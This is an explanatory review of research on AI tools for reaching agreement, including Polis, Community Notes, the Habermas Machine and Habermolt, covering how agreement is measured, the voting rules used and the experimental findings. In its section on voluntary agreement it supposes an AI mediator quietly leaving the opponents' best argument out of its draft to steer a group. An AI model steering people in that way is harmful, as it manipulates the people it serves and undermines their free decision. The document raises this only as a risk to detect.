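# Do AI tools help people reach agreement? The evidence from deliberation, negotiation and translation

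## What counts as agreement, and how do studies measure it?

AI tools for reaching agreement help people who disagree find a position, deal or wording they can all accept. Most recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language. Researchers have tried them with strangers discussing public policy, a buyer and a seller disputing a refund, and players trading chips in a bargaining game.

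Those experiments are hard to compare because "agreement" means something different in nearly every one. One study measures whether people liked a paragraph, while another counts the disputes that ended with somebody walking out. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the results make little sense unless the outcomes have separate names.

### The tools

Some tools map participants' opinions without joining the discussion. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people by how they voted and shows where the groups agree and disagree (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, 2026). Other systems write the common position. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's AI mediator, collects each person's opinion in private, drafts a group statement (a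 short text meant to express what the members can all accept) and revises it after the members criticise it (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The system in *Habermolt* (2026) gives people AI representatives, which propose and rank such statements for them. A group can adopt or reject a single statement, but after seeing a map of opinion it still has to work out what to do next.

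An AI facilitator joins a live discussion to guide the process, typically by summing up or asking questions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put such facilitators into five-minute text chats among three people. An AI mediator proposes wording or terms to the parties in a dispute. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) built one for a dispute between an online buyer and seller.

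Negotiation tools differ mainly in who makes the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the same AI: an adviser that suggests a move the user may change, a coach that comments on a move the user has drafted, and a delegate that makes the move without asking. Translation tools put each side's words into the other's language. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists translation among the things LLMs can do for public debate, along with summarising it and helping people express their views clearly.

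### Five outcomes that share a name

Endorsement, meaning how strongly participants say they agree with a group statement, can be high even when the group remains divided on the underlying question. In an invented example, five neighbours are arguing over whether the council should close their road to through traffic. Three want the closure and two oppose it. An AI mediator reads their opinions and writes that the street should be safe for children, that deliveries must still get through, and that the council should count the traffic before it decides. All five say they strongly agree with this statement, so endorsement is as high as it can be, but three still want the closure and two still oppose it.

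In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" in a sense from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A text that records what a group shares and where its members differ may be just what they need for their next meeting. But people can endorse a text without changing their minds. In the 2024 experiments with the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues found that participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds.

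Changes of mind can bring convergence, which means that participants' own positions on an issue move closer together. A group can converge without agreeing on a text or making a decision. For example, the fiercest opponent might soften after hearing about a near miss outside the school, and the keenest supporter might soften after listening to the shopkeeper.

The neighbours can also settle without converging. Negotiators reach a settlement when they accept a deal, and an impasse when they stop without one. The five might accept a six-month trial closure while each keeps the opinion they arrived with.

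The fact that people reached a deal also doesn't show how good it is. Suppose the parents care only about the hour when school starts, and the shopkeeper only about afternoon deliveries. A closure on alternate days gives each of them half of what they want, while a closure during the school hour gives both everything they want. Both deals are settlements, but the school-hour deal has the higher joint value, which is the total worth of a deal to all parties, with each party's share measured by its own preferences.

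Finally, some studies measure how people feel. The neighbours might go home liking each other more, and pleased with the software, with nothing else changed. In the experiment reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested messages to one of the people in a divisive political chat. The partner reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents air their views. Their policy positions did not move, so the result shows greater tolerance but not convergence. Similarly, the groups that Parisi and colleagues studied preferred to have a live facilitator, though it did not measurably bring them closer. In the bargaining game of Zhu and colleagues, players liked the adviser best, but only access to the delegate gave any hint of a higher joint value, and that hint did not survive a correction for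 testing several tools at once.

Which of these outcomes matters depends on the task. A refund dispute can be settled without the buyer adopting the seller's views, but theorists of democracy tend to want more from a public debate. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish deliberation from adding up preferences because people who deliberate reflect, justify themselves to each other and sometimes change what they want. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a stronger objection from Volpe, a critic who argues that optimising for consensus may be at odds with deliberation itself. On Volpe's reading of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the Habermas Machine is named, a proper discussion needs some consensus before it can start, but consensus is not its purpose. If Volpe is right, a tool could raise every score without improving a public debate. The objection is much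 weaker when the parties' aim is to make a deal.

### Putting numbers on them

Endorsement is the easiest kind of agreement to measure. Tessler and colleagues asked people "do you personally agree with this statement?" and offered seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also had people rank statements against each other, but rankings are weaker evidence of endorsement because someone can prefer one statement to another and still reject both.

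The same experiments measured divisions within a group using a group agreement index, which is the share of the group on the larger side of an issue minus the share on the smaller side, in percentage points. If four neighbours support the closure and one opposes it, the index is 80 − 20 = 60. A three-to-two split gives 60 − 40 = 20. A neutral member counts in the total but on neither side, so four in favour and one undecided gives 80. An even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100.

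In a group of five, one person crossing from the minority to the majority raises this index by 40 points. The Habermas Machine raised it by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one such crossing for every five groups if nobody else changes sides.

The index also ignores how far apart people's answers are. If the neighbours rate the closure from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), and their answers move from 7, 6, 5, 2, 1 to 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, they are closer together, but the index stays at 20 because nobody changed sides. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, instead measured convergence as the change in the gap between the two most extreme members, which in this example shrinks from 6 to 2. This measure can also miss convergence, because the gap may not change if four people move closer together while one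 stays at the far end.

Joint value takes more work. Hale and Gratch had each human seller spread 100 points over the disputed issues according to how much the seller cared about them. The buyer, a part that they gave to an LLM, had fixed weights: 57 points for a refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's hostile review, 14 for keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 for an apology. The average seller put about 39 points on refusing the refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping the seller's review and 15 on an apology. Now take two possible deals, neither with an apology:

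| Deal | Buyer's points | Average seller's points | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews come down | 57 + 16 = 73 | 30 | 103 |
| No refund, both reviews stay up | 14 | 39 + 16 = 55 | 69 |

When a pair walked away without a deal, both sides scored zero. This is reasonable, but it means that average joint value rises whenever more pairs settle, even if the deals are no better. A rise in joint value is therefore easier to interpret alongside the settlement rate.

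Studies mostly measure feelings with questionnaires. Hale and Gratch instead had an LLM grade the emotion in each message and compared a sample of its grades with human grades. The correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation) was 0.58 for anger and 0.03 for fear, so their findings on anger are much more reliable than those on fear.

### How large is a gain, and compared with what?

Every study has its own scale, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. For example, Li and colleagues had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. In some groups, each member first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions about the member's own reasoning. An LLM scored the discussion transcripts, and the chatbot groups scored higher than groups without this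 preparation, with d = 0.31. 61.8% of the chatbot groups scored above the median unprepared group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Cohen, the statistician who proposed these labels, called them arbitrary. Effect sizes also differ between fields. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites values of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology, and by that standard 0.31 is close to medium. A small effect can also matter a great deal if the stakes are high. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of a programme that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1.

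Small effects are hard to detect because halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of groups a study needs. Parisi and colleagues planned their larger experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.19 on consensus. Each group tried every condition, so their d divides by the spread of the differences between a group's own rounds. By their formula, the experiment needed about 264 groups, but 225 finished. When a study like this finds no effect, a medium-sized effect is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

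The measured effect of an AI tool also depends on the comparison group, because people who talk to each other tend to move closer even without AI. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, groups whose members had spent the seven minutes watching an irrelevant video still narrowed the gap between their extremes by 0.37 points during the discussion. The chatbot groups narrowed it by 0.56, so the chatbot's share looks more like 0.19 than the full 0.56 that a study without the video groups would have reported. Groups whose members answered much the same reflective questions alone, in writing, narrowed the gap by 0.45, so part of the 0.19 may come from reflection rather than from the AI.

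When a tool shows people each other's opinions, any rise in agreement might come from reading those opinions rather than from the tool's mediation. Tessler and colleagues tested this by having separate groups read and rate one another's views without a mediator, and the agreement index in those groups did not change.

The value of a comparison with human helpers depends on who the humans were. Hale and Gratch used crowd workers with a page of instructions. Tessler and colleagues picked a group member at random, gave that person some training and promised a bonus for good statements. Beating such people shows that the task is not trivial, but it is little evidence of how the AI would compare with professionals. Hale and Gratch accept that high-stakes use would require a test against trained mediators. Parisi and colleagues left out human facilitators, reasoning that hardly anyone hires one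 for a five-minute meeting, so the realistic alternative to the AI is no help. That is fair for a quick team meeting, but not for a divorce or a ceasefire, where the parties might otherwise have an experienced mediator.

### When is a gain real?

The first question to ask about any reported gain is whether the comparison was fair, meaning that people without the tool had the same time and information, as well as their usual help.

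Some studies can show whether the gain appears in behaviour as well as in ratings. Accepting a deal or dividing money can have consequences that ticking "agree" does not, and several of the experiments included such consequences. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, participants split a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. In Hale and Gratch's, sellers earned a bonus that depended on the deal they got. Behaviour can also be distorted, however. The charity experiment gave more weight to groups that agreed more, so participants had a reason to agree whatever they thought.

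The typical experiment ends within an hour or so, which reveals little about whether agreement lasts. Gains can disappear even in that time. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants who had just finished a chatbot session reported understanding their opponents' reasoning better than either comparison group did, but by the end of the group discussion the difference was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that the other participants caught up by learning from real opponents what the chatbot users had learned earlier. Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether people still accept an AI-mediated proposal when the time comes to carry it out.

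Studies can also ask whether people agreed freely. Hale and Gratch take from the mediation literature the rule that a mediator helps the parties settle voluntarily and does not impose a solution. Enríquez and colleagues ask that people choose without manipulation or undue influence, and they count distorted information, hidden limits on a user's options and pressure towards a conclusion as violations. The danger is steering, in which the tool, rather than the members' own views, shifts what a group decides. Suppose the neighbours' mediator had quietly left the opponents' best argument out of its draft, and all five had signed and gone on to back the closure. Endorsement, settlement and the agreement index would all look excellent. To detect the steering, researchers would have to compare what groups decide with and without the tool.

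## How does software find or write a statement that a divided group will accept?

Sometimes a member of a divided group has already written a statement that the others would accept, and the software only has to find it. Polis looks for such statements by collecting votes on what participants write, while the Habermas Machine uses an LLM to write new ones. Both build a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, which records how much that person agrees with it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call this table a "will matrix". Polis fills it with real votes, and the Habermas Machine fills it mostly with predictions. Both then need a rule for choosing a statement, and different rules can lead to different choices from the same table.

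### Searching through people's own statements

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a question and some starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.

In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how the software finds groups in the votes. It counts each "agree" as 1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress a large table, then turns each person's row of votes into a point on a flat map, so that people who voted alike are close together. The software then divides the map into between two and five clusters, choosing the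 number that makes the clusters most compact and best separated.

To rank a statement, the software estimates how likely a random member of each cluster is to agree with it:

P = (1 + "agree" votes in the cluster) / (2 + all votes in the cluster)

The added 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an extreme result. A single "agree" gives 2/3 instead of 1, and a statement with no votes gets 1/2. A statement's score is the product of these estimates across all clusters. Small and colleagues call this score group-aware consensus, and others call it group-informed consensus.

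Suppose the neighbours' argument about closing their road to through traffic spreads, and 100 people vote. The software finds a cluster of 80, mostly parents, and a cluster of 20, mostly traders.

| Statement | Parents who agree | Traders who agree | Overall support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the road all day | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.939 × 0.227 = 0.21 |
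| Close it during the school run | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.695 × 0.682 = 0.47 |

The school-run closure scores higher than the all-day closure, although fewer people support it. The score is the product of the two clusters' figures, so a low figure in either cluster lowers it, and the 20 traders as a group count as much as the 80 parents.

The traders get this protection only because the software grouped them as a cluster. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues prefer rules that protect every possible subset of voters, including those no one identified beforehand.

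A high score also doesn't mean that a statement addresses the dispute. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used the score to choose which statements from the American public to include in a set of principles for an LLM. The median statement scored 0.70. There were two clusters, so a statement would get that score if about 84% of each cluster agreed with it. Many of the statements were therefore probably never very controversial. In the invented town, "children should be safe on their way to school" would score much higher than both statements in the table, but it wouldn't settle the dispute.

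The consensus scores depend on the clusters, which are less stable than they look on the map. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations. The software always divides participants into two to five clusters, even when there is little or no division in the group. It reported exactly two clusters in about three quarters of the conversations. It also starts each update from the previous clusters, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff grouped the final votes afresh, the number of clusters matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. Neither grouping is necessarily better, but different clusters give different consensus scores and possibly a different top-ranked statement.

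Polis also influences which statements collect votes, because its formula for choosing what to show next favours new statements, popular ones, and those that help to separate the clusters. After ten votes, a statement that everyone liked is 121 times as likely to be shown as an otherwise similar one that everyone disliked. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug switched this weighting off, so two conversations with the same settings could show people quite different selections depending on the date. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed. By August 2026, Agora and Voxit, which offer similar conversations, had replaced the Polis clustering code with a reimplementation named Red Dwarf.

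### Community Notes: agreement without clusters

Community Notes, which adds corrections and context to misleading posts on the social network X, looks for agreement across divides without sorting people into clusters. X shows a note publicly once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful, and Meta's *Community Notes* has a similar requirement. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which predicts each rating as a sum:

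predicted rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software learns all these numbers from the ratings alone. Viewpoints are positions on a line, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the last term is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The viewpoint term can account for a note's ratings if only one side likes it, but if both sides do, the software has to give the note a higher helpfulness value instead. The fitting procedure strengthens this effect by penalising large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. A note appears if its helpfulness reaches 0.40. X has since added further models and checks, but *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still gives this threshold.

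Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with a simpler rule that required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats rated the notes from the new method about three percentage points more helpful than those from the baselines, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

A single line can hide some disagreements, however. If two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust public health agencies both find a note helpful, the model doesn't count this as agreement across a divide. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second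 division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Even so, whoever sets the number of dimensions also decides which kinds of disagreement a statement can get credit for bridging.

### Writing a new statement

Neither system can find a statement that nobody has written. If no one in the town had suggested closing the road just for the school run, Polis could have found nothing better than the all-day closure.

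Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had an LLM write the statement instead. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them into small groups and asked each person to write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. They then gave the opinions to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had fine-tuned it (trained it further for this task) on statements from earlier rounds that participants had rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality.

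The model wrote 16 candidate statements, and a second model, called a reward model, picked the best. Reward models predict how much people will like a piece of text. Developers commonly use them to train chatbots, and those versions usually predict the taste of a generic user. Bakker and colleagues' reward model also read the opinion of the person whose reaction it was predicting, so it could score the same statement high for one group member and low for another.

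The model learned from participants' ratings to predict which of two statements a person would prefer. Each person rated six statements, which makes 15 possible pairs. The Habermas Machine's reward model learns from similar pairs using a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If two statements have scores a and b for a group member, the chance that the member prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%.

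The software still has to combine the members' scores into one score for the group, and economists have several rules for doing this. For example, five members might rate one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and all rate another draft 5. The utilitarian rule ranks drafts by their average rating, so the first draft wins, 5.8 to 5. The Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks them by their lowest rating, so the second wins, 5 to 1. Bakker and colleagues tested several such rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They used the utilitarian rule for their main results.

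People preferred the resulting statements to those from LLMs that had only been given instructions more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time. The full system also beat a fine-tuned model that lacked the final selection step, so choosing among drafts helped. In another test, the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, which suggests that the statements reflected what people had written and weren't just so general that anyone would accept them.

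### The Habermas Machine's loop

The Habermas Machine, from several of the same researchers, adds a round of criticism and replaces the averaging with elections. Tessler and colleagues describe a process that takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
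3. A personalized reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The software holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings, in which every member's vote counts equally, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The members read and rank those statements, and an election with their real votes picks the initial group statement.
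6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The LLM writes new candidates from the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques. Simulated elections and then a real one choose among them as before.
8. The members say whether they prefer the initial statement or the revised one.

The simulated elections save members a lot of reading. According to Chooi and colleagues, members rank four statements at a time, so the simulations discard 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone sees them. But the reward model has only a paragraph or two about each member. If it misjudges someone's preferences, it may help eliminate a draft that person would have liked, and members can't bring it back in the real vote.

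Tessler and colleagues took the idea of collecting opinions and critiques privately from caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party alone before proposing something to all of them. They say this avoids problems with open discussion, where some people talk more than others, some exaggerate their position to pull the group towards it, and some say what they think will please. In their procedure, members see proposed group statements and never have to answer each other directly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that members also miss each other's tone and expressions and don't get to know each other. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group with ill-informed opinions may get an ill-informed statement.

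### Why near-duplicates matter

An LLM that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions will probably repeat itself, and under some voting rules the repetition could change the result. Suppose the five neighbours are choosing among three almost identical proposals for a trial closure and one draft that rejects any closure. Three neighbours want a trial, but each ranks a different version first. The other two rank the rejection first. If only first choices count, the rejection wins with two votes to each trial draft's one, even though three of the five neighbours prefer every trial draft to the rejection.

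The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Each trial draft beats the rejection by three votes to two, so one of the trial drafts wins however many copies there are. A draft that beats every other draft always wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory.

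Voting theorists call this resistance to copies "independence of clones". Chooi and colleagues point out that it holds only if every voter treats the copies alike, so drafts that are merely similar can still affect the outcome. They also doubt that a voting rule should ignore copies at all. If an LLM writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, such a rule counts the 99 as a single option, and the insulting draft wins if a slight majority prefers it. More broadly, they object that the Schulze method favours majorities.

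Rankings do have one advantage over the averages that Bakker and colleagues used, which make sense only if one person's 5 out of 7 means the same as another's. An election based on rankings doesn't need that assumption.

### Which models do builders use?

The Habermas Machine uses a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that received only a prompt, and found evidence that the fine-tuned model did better. They suggest that fine-tuning a larger model would improve the results. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old too, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether current models need fine-tuning for this task.

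At least one public platform, Habermolt, runs on an off-the-shelf model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It opened to users in 2026 and also lets people connect agents that run on other models. Newer models can process far more text. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, but estimated that Gemini 1.5 could process a thousand opinions at once.

### Several statements instead of one

A large group may be too divided for any single statement to be both acceptable and informative. Generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues, instead produces a short list of statements that represents views in proportion to how many participants hold them. If the list has five statements for 100 people, 20 people who share a view are entitled to one of them, even if the other 80 dislike it.

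Chooi and colleagues describe two kinds of query that the method needs. One produces a new statement that does as well as possible with a given set of people, and the other gives a person's reaction to a given statement. An LLM can write the new statements and predict the reactions. In the example, the software could first look for a statement that 20 people strongly support, set those people aside, look for one that 20 of the remaining 80 support, and repeat this until it had five statements.

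The resulting list can represent a minority's views, but no statement on it has to appeal to people on different sides. It's therefore more useful for showing a parliament or an assembly what people think than for drafting a text that everyone will sign. People may feel better represented by this sort of approach. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary of opinion from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

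### Letting AI representatives do the deliberating

All these systems need people to turn up, read, and either vote or write. Habermolt tries to remove most of that work. An AI representative interviews its user and keeps notes on their views, then joins discussions at intervals the user has set, without asking about each one. In each discussion, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the candidate statements, and may add a candidate of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement from these rankings.

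The process has no rounds. When a new candidate statement arrives, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The candidate keeps that position until the representatives next review it. Users can edit anything their representative has written, which also triggers a recount. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions.

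Its builders compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, in ten of these discussions. Two LLMs judged the results. For each representative, they decided whether a statement matched the user's views better than one that a single LLM call had produced. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily a policymaker could act on it. The figures in *Habermolt* for the platform's own method and for a single LLM call with an instruction to be specific were:

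| Method | Preferred to the plain LLM statement (judge 1 / judge 2) | Ease of acting on it (judge 1 / judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives write and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One LLM call, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The builders conclude that a statement can't easily be both representative and specific. This makes sense, since naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to object to. Specific statements got much less support when the first LLM judged them, but only slightly less when the second did. No users judged the statements, so it's unclear which LLM was more accurate.

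The opinions may be a bigger problem. The builders measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, with 1 meaning the closest possible match in meaning. Opinions that representatives wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but the pattern suggests the LLM partly filled in its own usual answer where it knew too little about the user. Representatives with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

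As a safeguard, users can correct such mistakes, and they get a weekly email inviting them to check something their representative has done. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a representative hosted on the platform, 8 had ever revised one. A correction that reaches the representative's notes affects only future discussions. Opinions the representative has already submitted elsewhere keep counting towards the result unless the user finds and changes each one.

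## What did the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, achieve in experiments?

Tessler and colleagues asked people to judge the Habermas Machine's statements, which were based on those people's own opinions, whereas Habermolt's builders had LLMs judge its statements. Tessler's team recruited 5,734 people in the UK, some to help train the Habermas Machine and the rest to test it, and registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance. Much later work on AI mediation builds on or disputes these experiments.

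In a typical session, five people considered three questions in about an hour. They rated their positions before the first question and again after the last. The questions, which an LLM generated from 175 examples written by the researchers, included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service. The researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results cover contentious topics but not the most inflammatory ones.

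### The contest with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, each including one amateur mediator. Mediators could earn up to about 50% more for writing good statements. For each question, the group saw one statement by its mediator and one by the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

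That lead is clear but small, since two equally good mediators would each win 50% of the time. Participants also rated the machine's statements more highly than the human ones. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for endorsement and 1.54 times as great for quality of argument. These ratios convert roughly to effect sizes of d = 0.17 and d = 0.24, which are small by the usual standards.

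The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators' statements, and length affected the ratings. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human mediators', better at capturing the majority's view, and less like one person's own opinion. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarising. Tessler and colleagues list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages in their article's summary, despite the lack of a significant difference on the direct question of whether the statements were fair summaries.

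This contest had no critique round, so it compared only first drafts. It didn't test how well the human mediators would have done if they had revised their drafts after reading the group's objections, as the machine does in its full procedure.

Tessler and colleagues emphasize the machine's speed more than its ability to outperform people. It produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. In their 2026 essay, they describe human mediators as competitive with the AI in groups of up to five, and argue that its real advantage would come with hundreds or thousands of opinions, which no person could combine.

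They have not tested it at that size. The essay acknowledges that statements written to win endorsement from a very large group might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was accurate. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect all 111 statements. However, a view held by two people at every table could disappear at the first step because it would be a minority view at each one, even though 200 people held it.

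### What the critiques added

The main experiments used the full procedure, with critiques, and involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. In the final choice, participants in the three sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

People might prefer a revision just because they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. To test for this, the researchers recruited 50 more groups in which everyone wrote critiques. Participants then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that was given the critiques and one that wasn't. They ranked the statements written with the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, the content of the critiques must have improved the statements.

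The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to the 2026 essay, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. This fits Bakker and colleagues' earlier finding that choosing among drafts helped even when the drafting model stayed the same.

### Did people's positions move?

Between the start and the end of the session, the group agreement index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of groups. The average rise of about eight points is equivalent to one person in every five groups, or one person in 25, switching from the minority to the majority. Two undecided people joining the majority would have the same effect as one such switch.

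The average understates the gain in groups that began divided. In the first set, 22.8% of groups were unanimous before they started, so their index couldn't rise. The other groups must have gained at least 11 points on average to produce the overall figure of 8.6. By the end, 38.6% of groups in that set were unanimous, a net gain of about one group in six.

Participants' own reports suggest that many liked the group statement without changing their view. They said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds, had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%, and had changed in some other way in 4.6%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they picked the final group statement, rather than the opinion they had originally written, as the best expression of their current view. Participants who didn't report an unchanged view can account for at most 39.7% of rounds, so in at least 26.9% of all rounds people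 reported no change and still preferred the group statement to their own. It apparently expressed what they already thought better than their own wording had.

The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions reflected the initial views of others in their group. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement helps people shift their positions. But participants who were already coming round to the others' view could also have endorsed the statement more strongly because it reflected that view.

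### Was there a fair comparison with ordinary discussion?

In the 75 comparison groups, whose 372 members only rated each other's opinions, the agreement index changed by −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between these groups and the mediated ones was statistically significant.

The people in this comparison read and rated one another's opinions, but they couldn't ask a question, answer an objection or offer a concession. They also had no critique round and no shared text to work on. Tessler and colleagues describe them as having "directly exchanged views, unmediated", which makes it sound as if they had a conversation. The comparison shows that reading and rating opinions isn't enough to bring people together, but not that the machine does better than a discussion.

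An ordinary discussion might well have moved people, as it did in the video-watching groups studied by Li and colleagues. That study used a different measure from the group agreement index, so the two results can't be compared exactly. Repeating the Habermas Machine experiment with some groups that simply talked for the same length of time would test this directly.

The comparison with human mediators also casts doubt on how much of the convergence was due to AI. In rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, participants' positions converged to a similar extent. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the cause may be caucus mediation itself rather than anything specific to the AI. The analysis was exploratory and covered only rounds in which the human had done well, so it doesn't show what an average human mediator would achieve. But if the interpretation is right, the AI mainly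 makes an existing method faster and cheaper.

### Majorities gained people and minorities gained space

A mediator that maximises approval could simply write what the majority wants. The researchers tested for this by measuring where each text stood between the two sides of a question:

1. A language tool called a sentence encoder turned every opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
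2. It did the same for two reference sentences, one agreeing with a proposal and one disagreeing with it, such as "We should raise taxes" and its negation.
3. The researchers drew a line between the two reference points and recorded where each opinion and statement fell along it.
4. They then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions needed to have in a mixture of all the opinions for the mixture to match the group statement.

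If the minority's opinions sit at 0 on this line and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. This was the average weight in the machine's first statements, and minorities made up 29% of group members on average, so the machine represented them in proportion to their size. After the critiques, the minority's weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority, members of the minority objected, and the machine used their objections.

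The reliability of these weights depends on how accurate the measure is. Opinions' places on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions people gave in the survey, so the encoder picked up much of what separates the two sides but also missed a good deal. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often depends on a new way of framing an issue, which a point between two existing positions can't capture. The outside raters, who judged the statements by reading them, had found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view.

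Proportional treatment may also be easier with five opinions than with many. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which LLMs summarised 1,000 opinions at a time, on tariffs and on how AI might change people's lives. Every model's summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. The test had no critique round to reveal what the summaries had missed.

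People tended to move towards the majority's position, even though the Habermas Machine's text moved towards the minority's. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority grew in 20–26%. One possible explanation is that members of a minority find it easier to accept the majority's position once the text acknowledges their concerns, but the experiments didn't test this.

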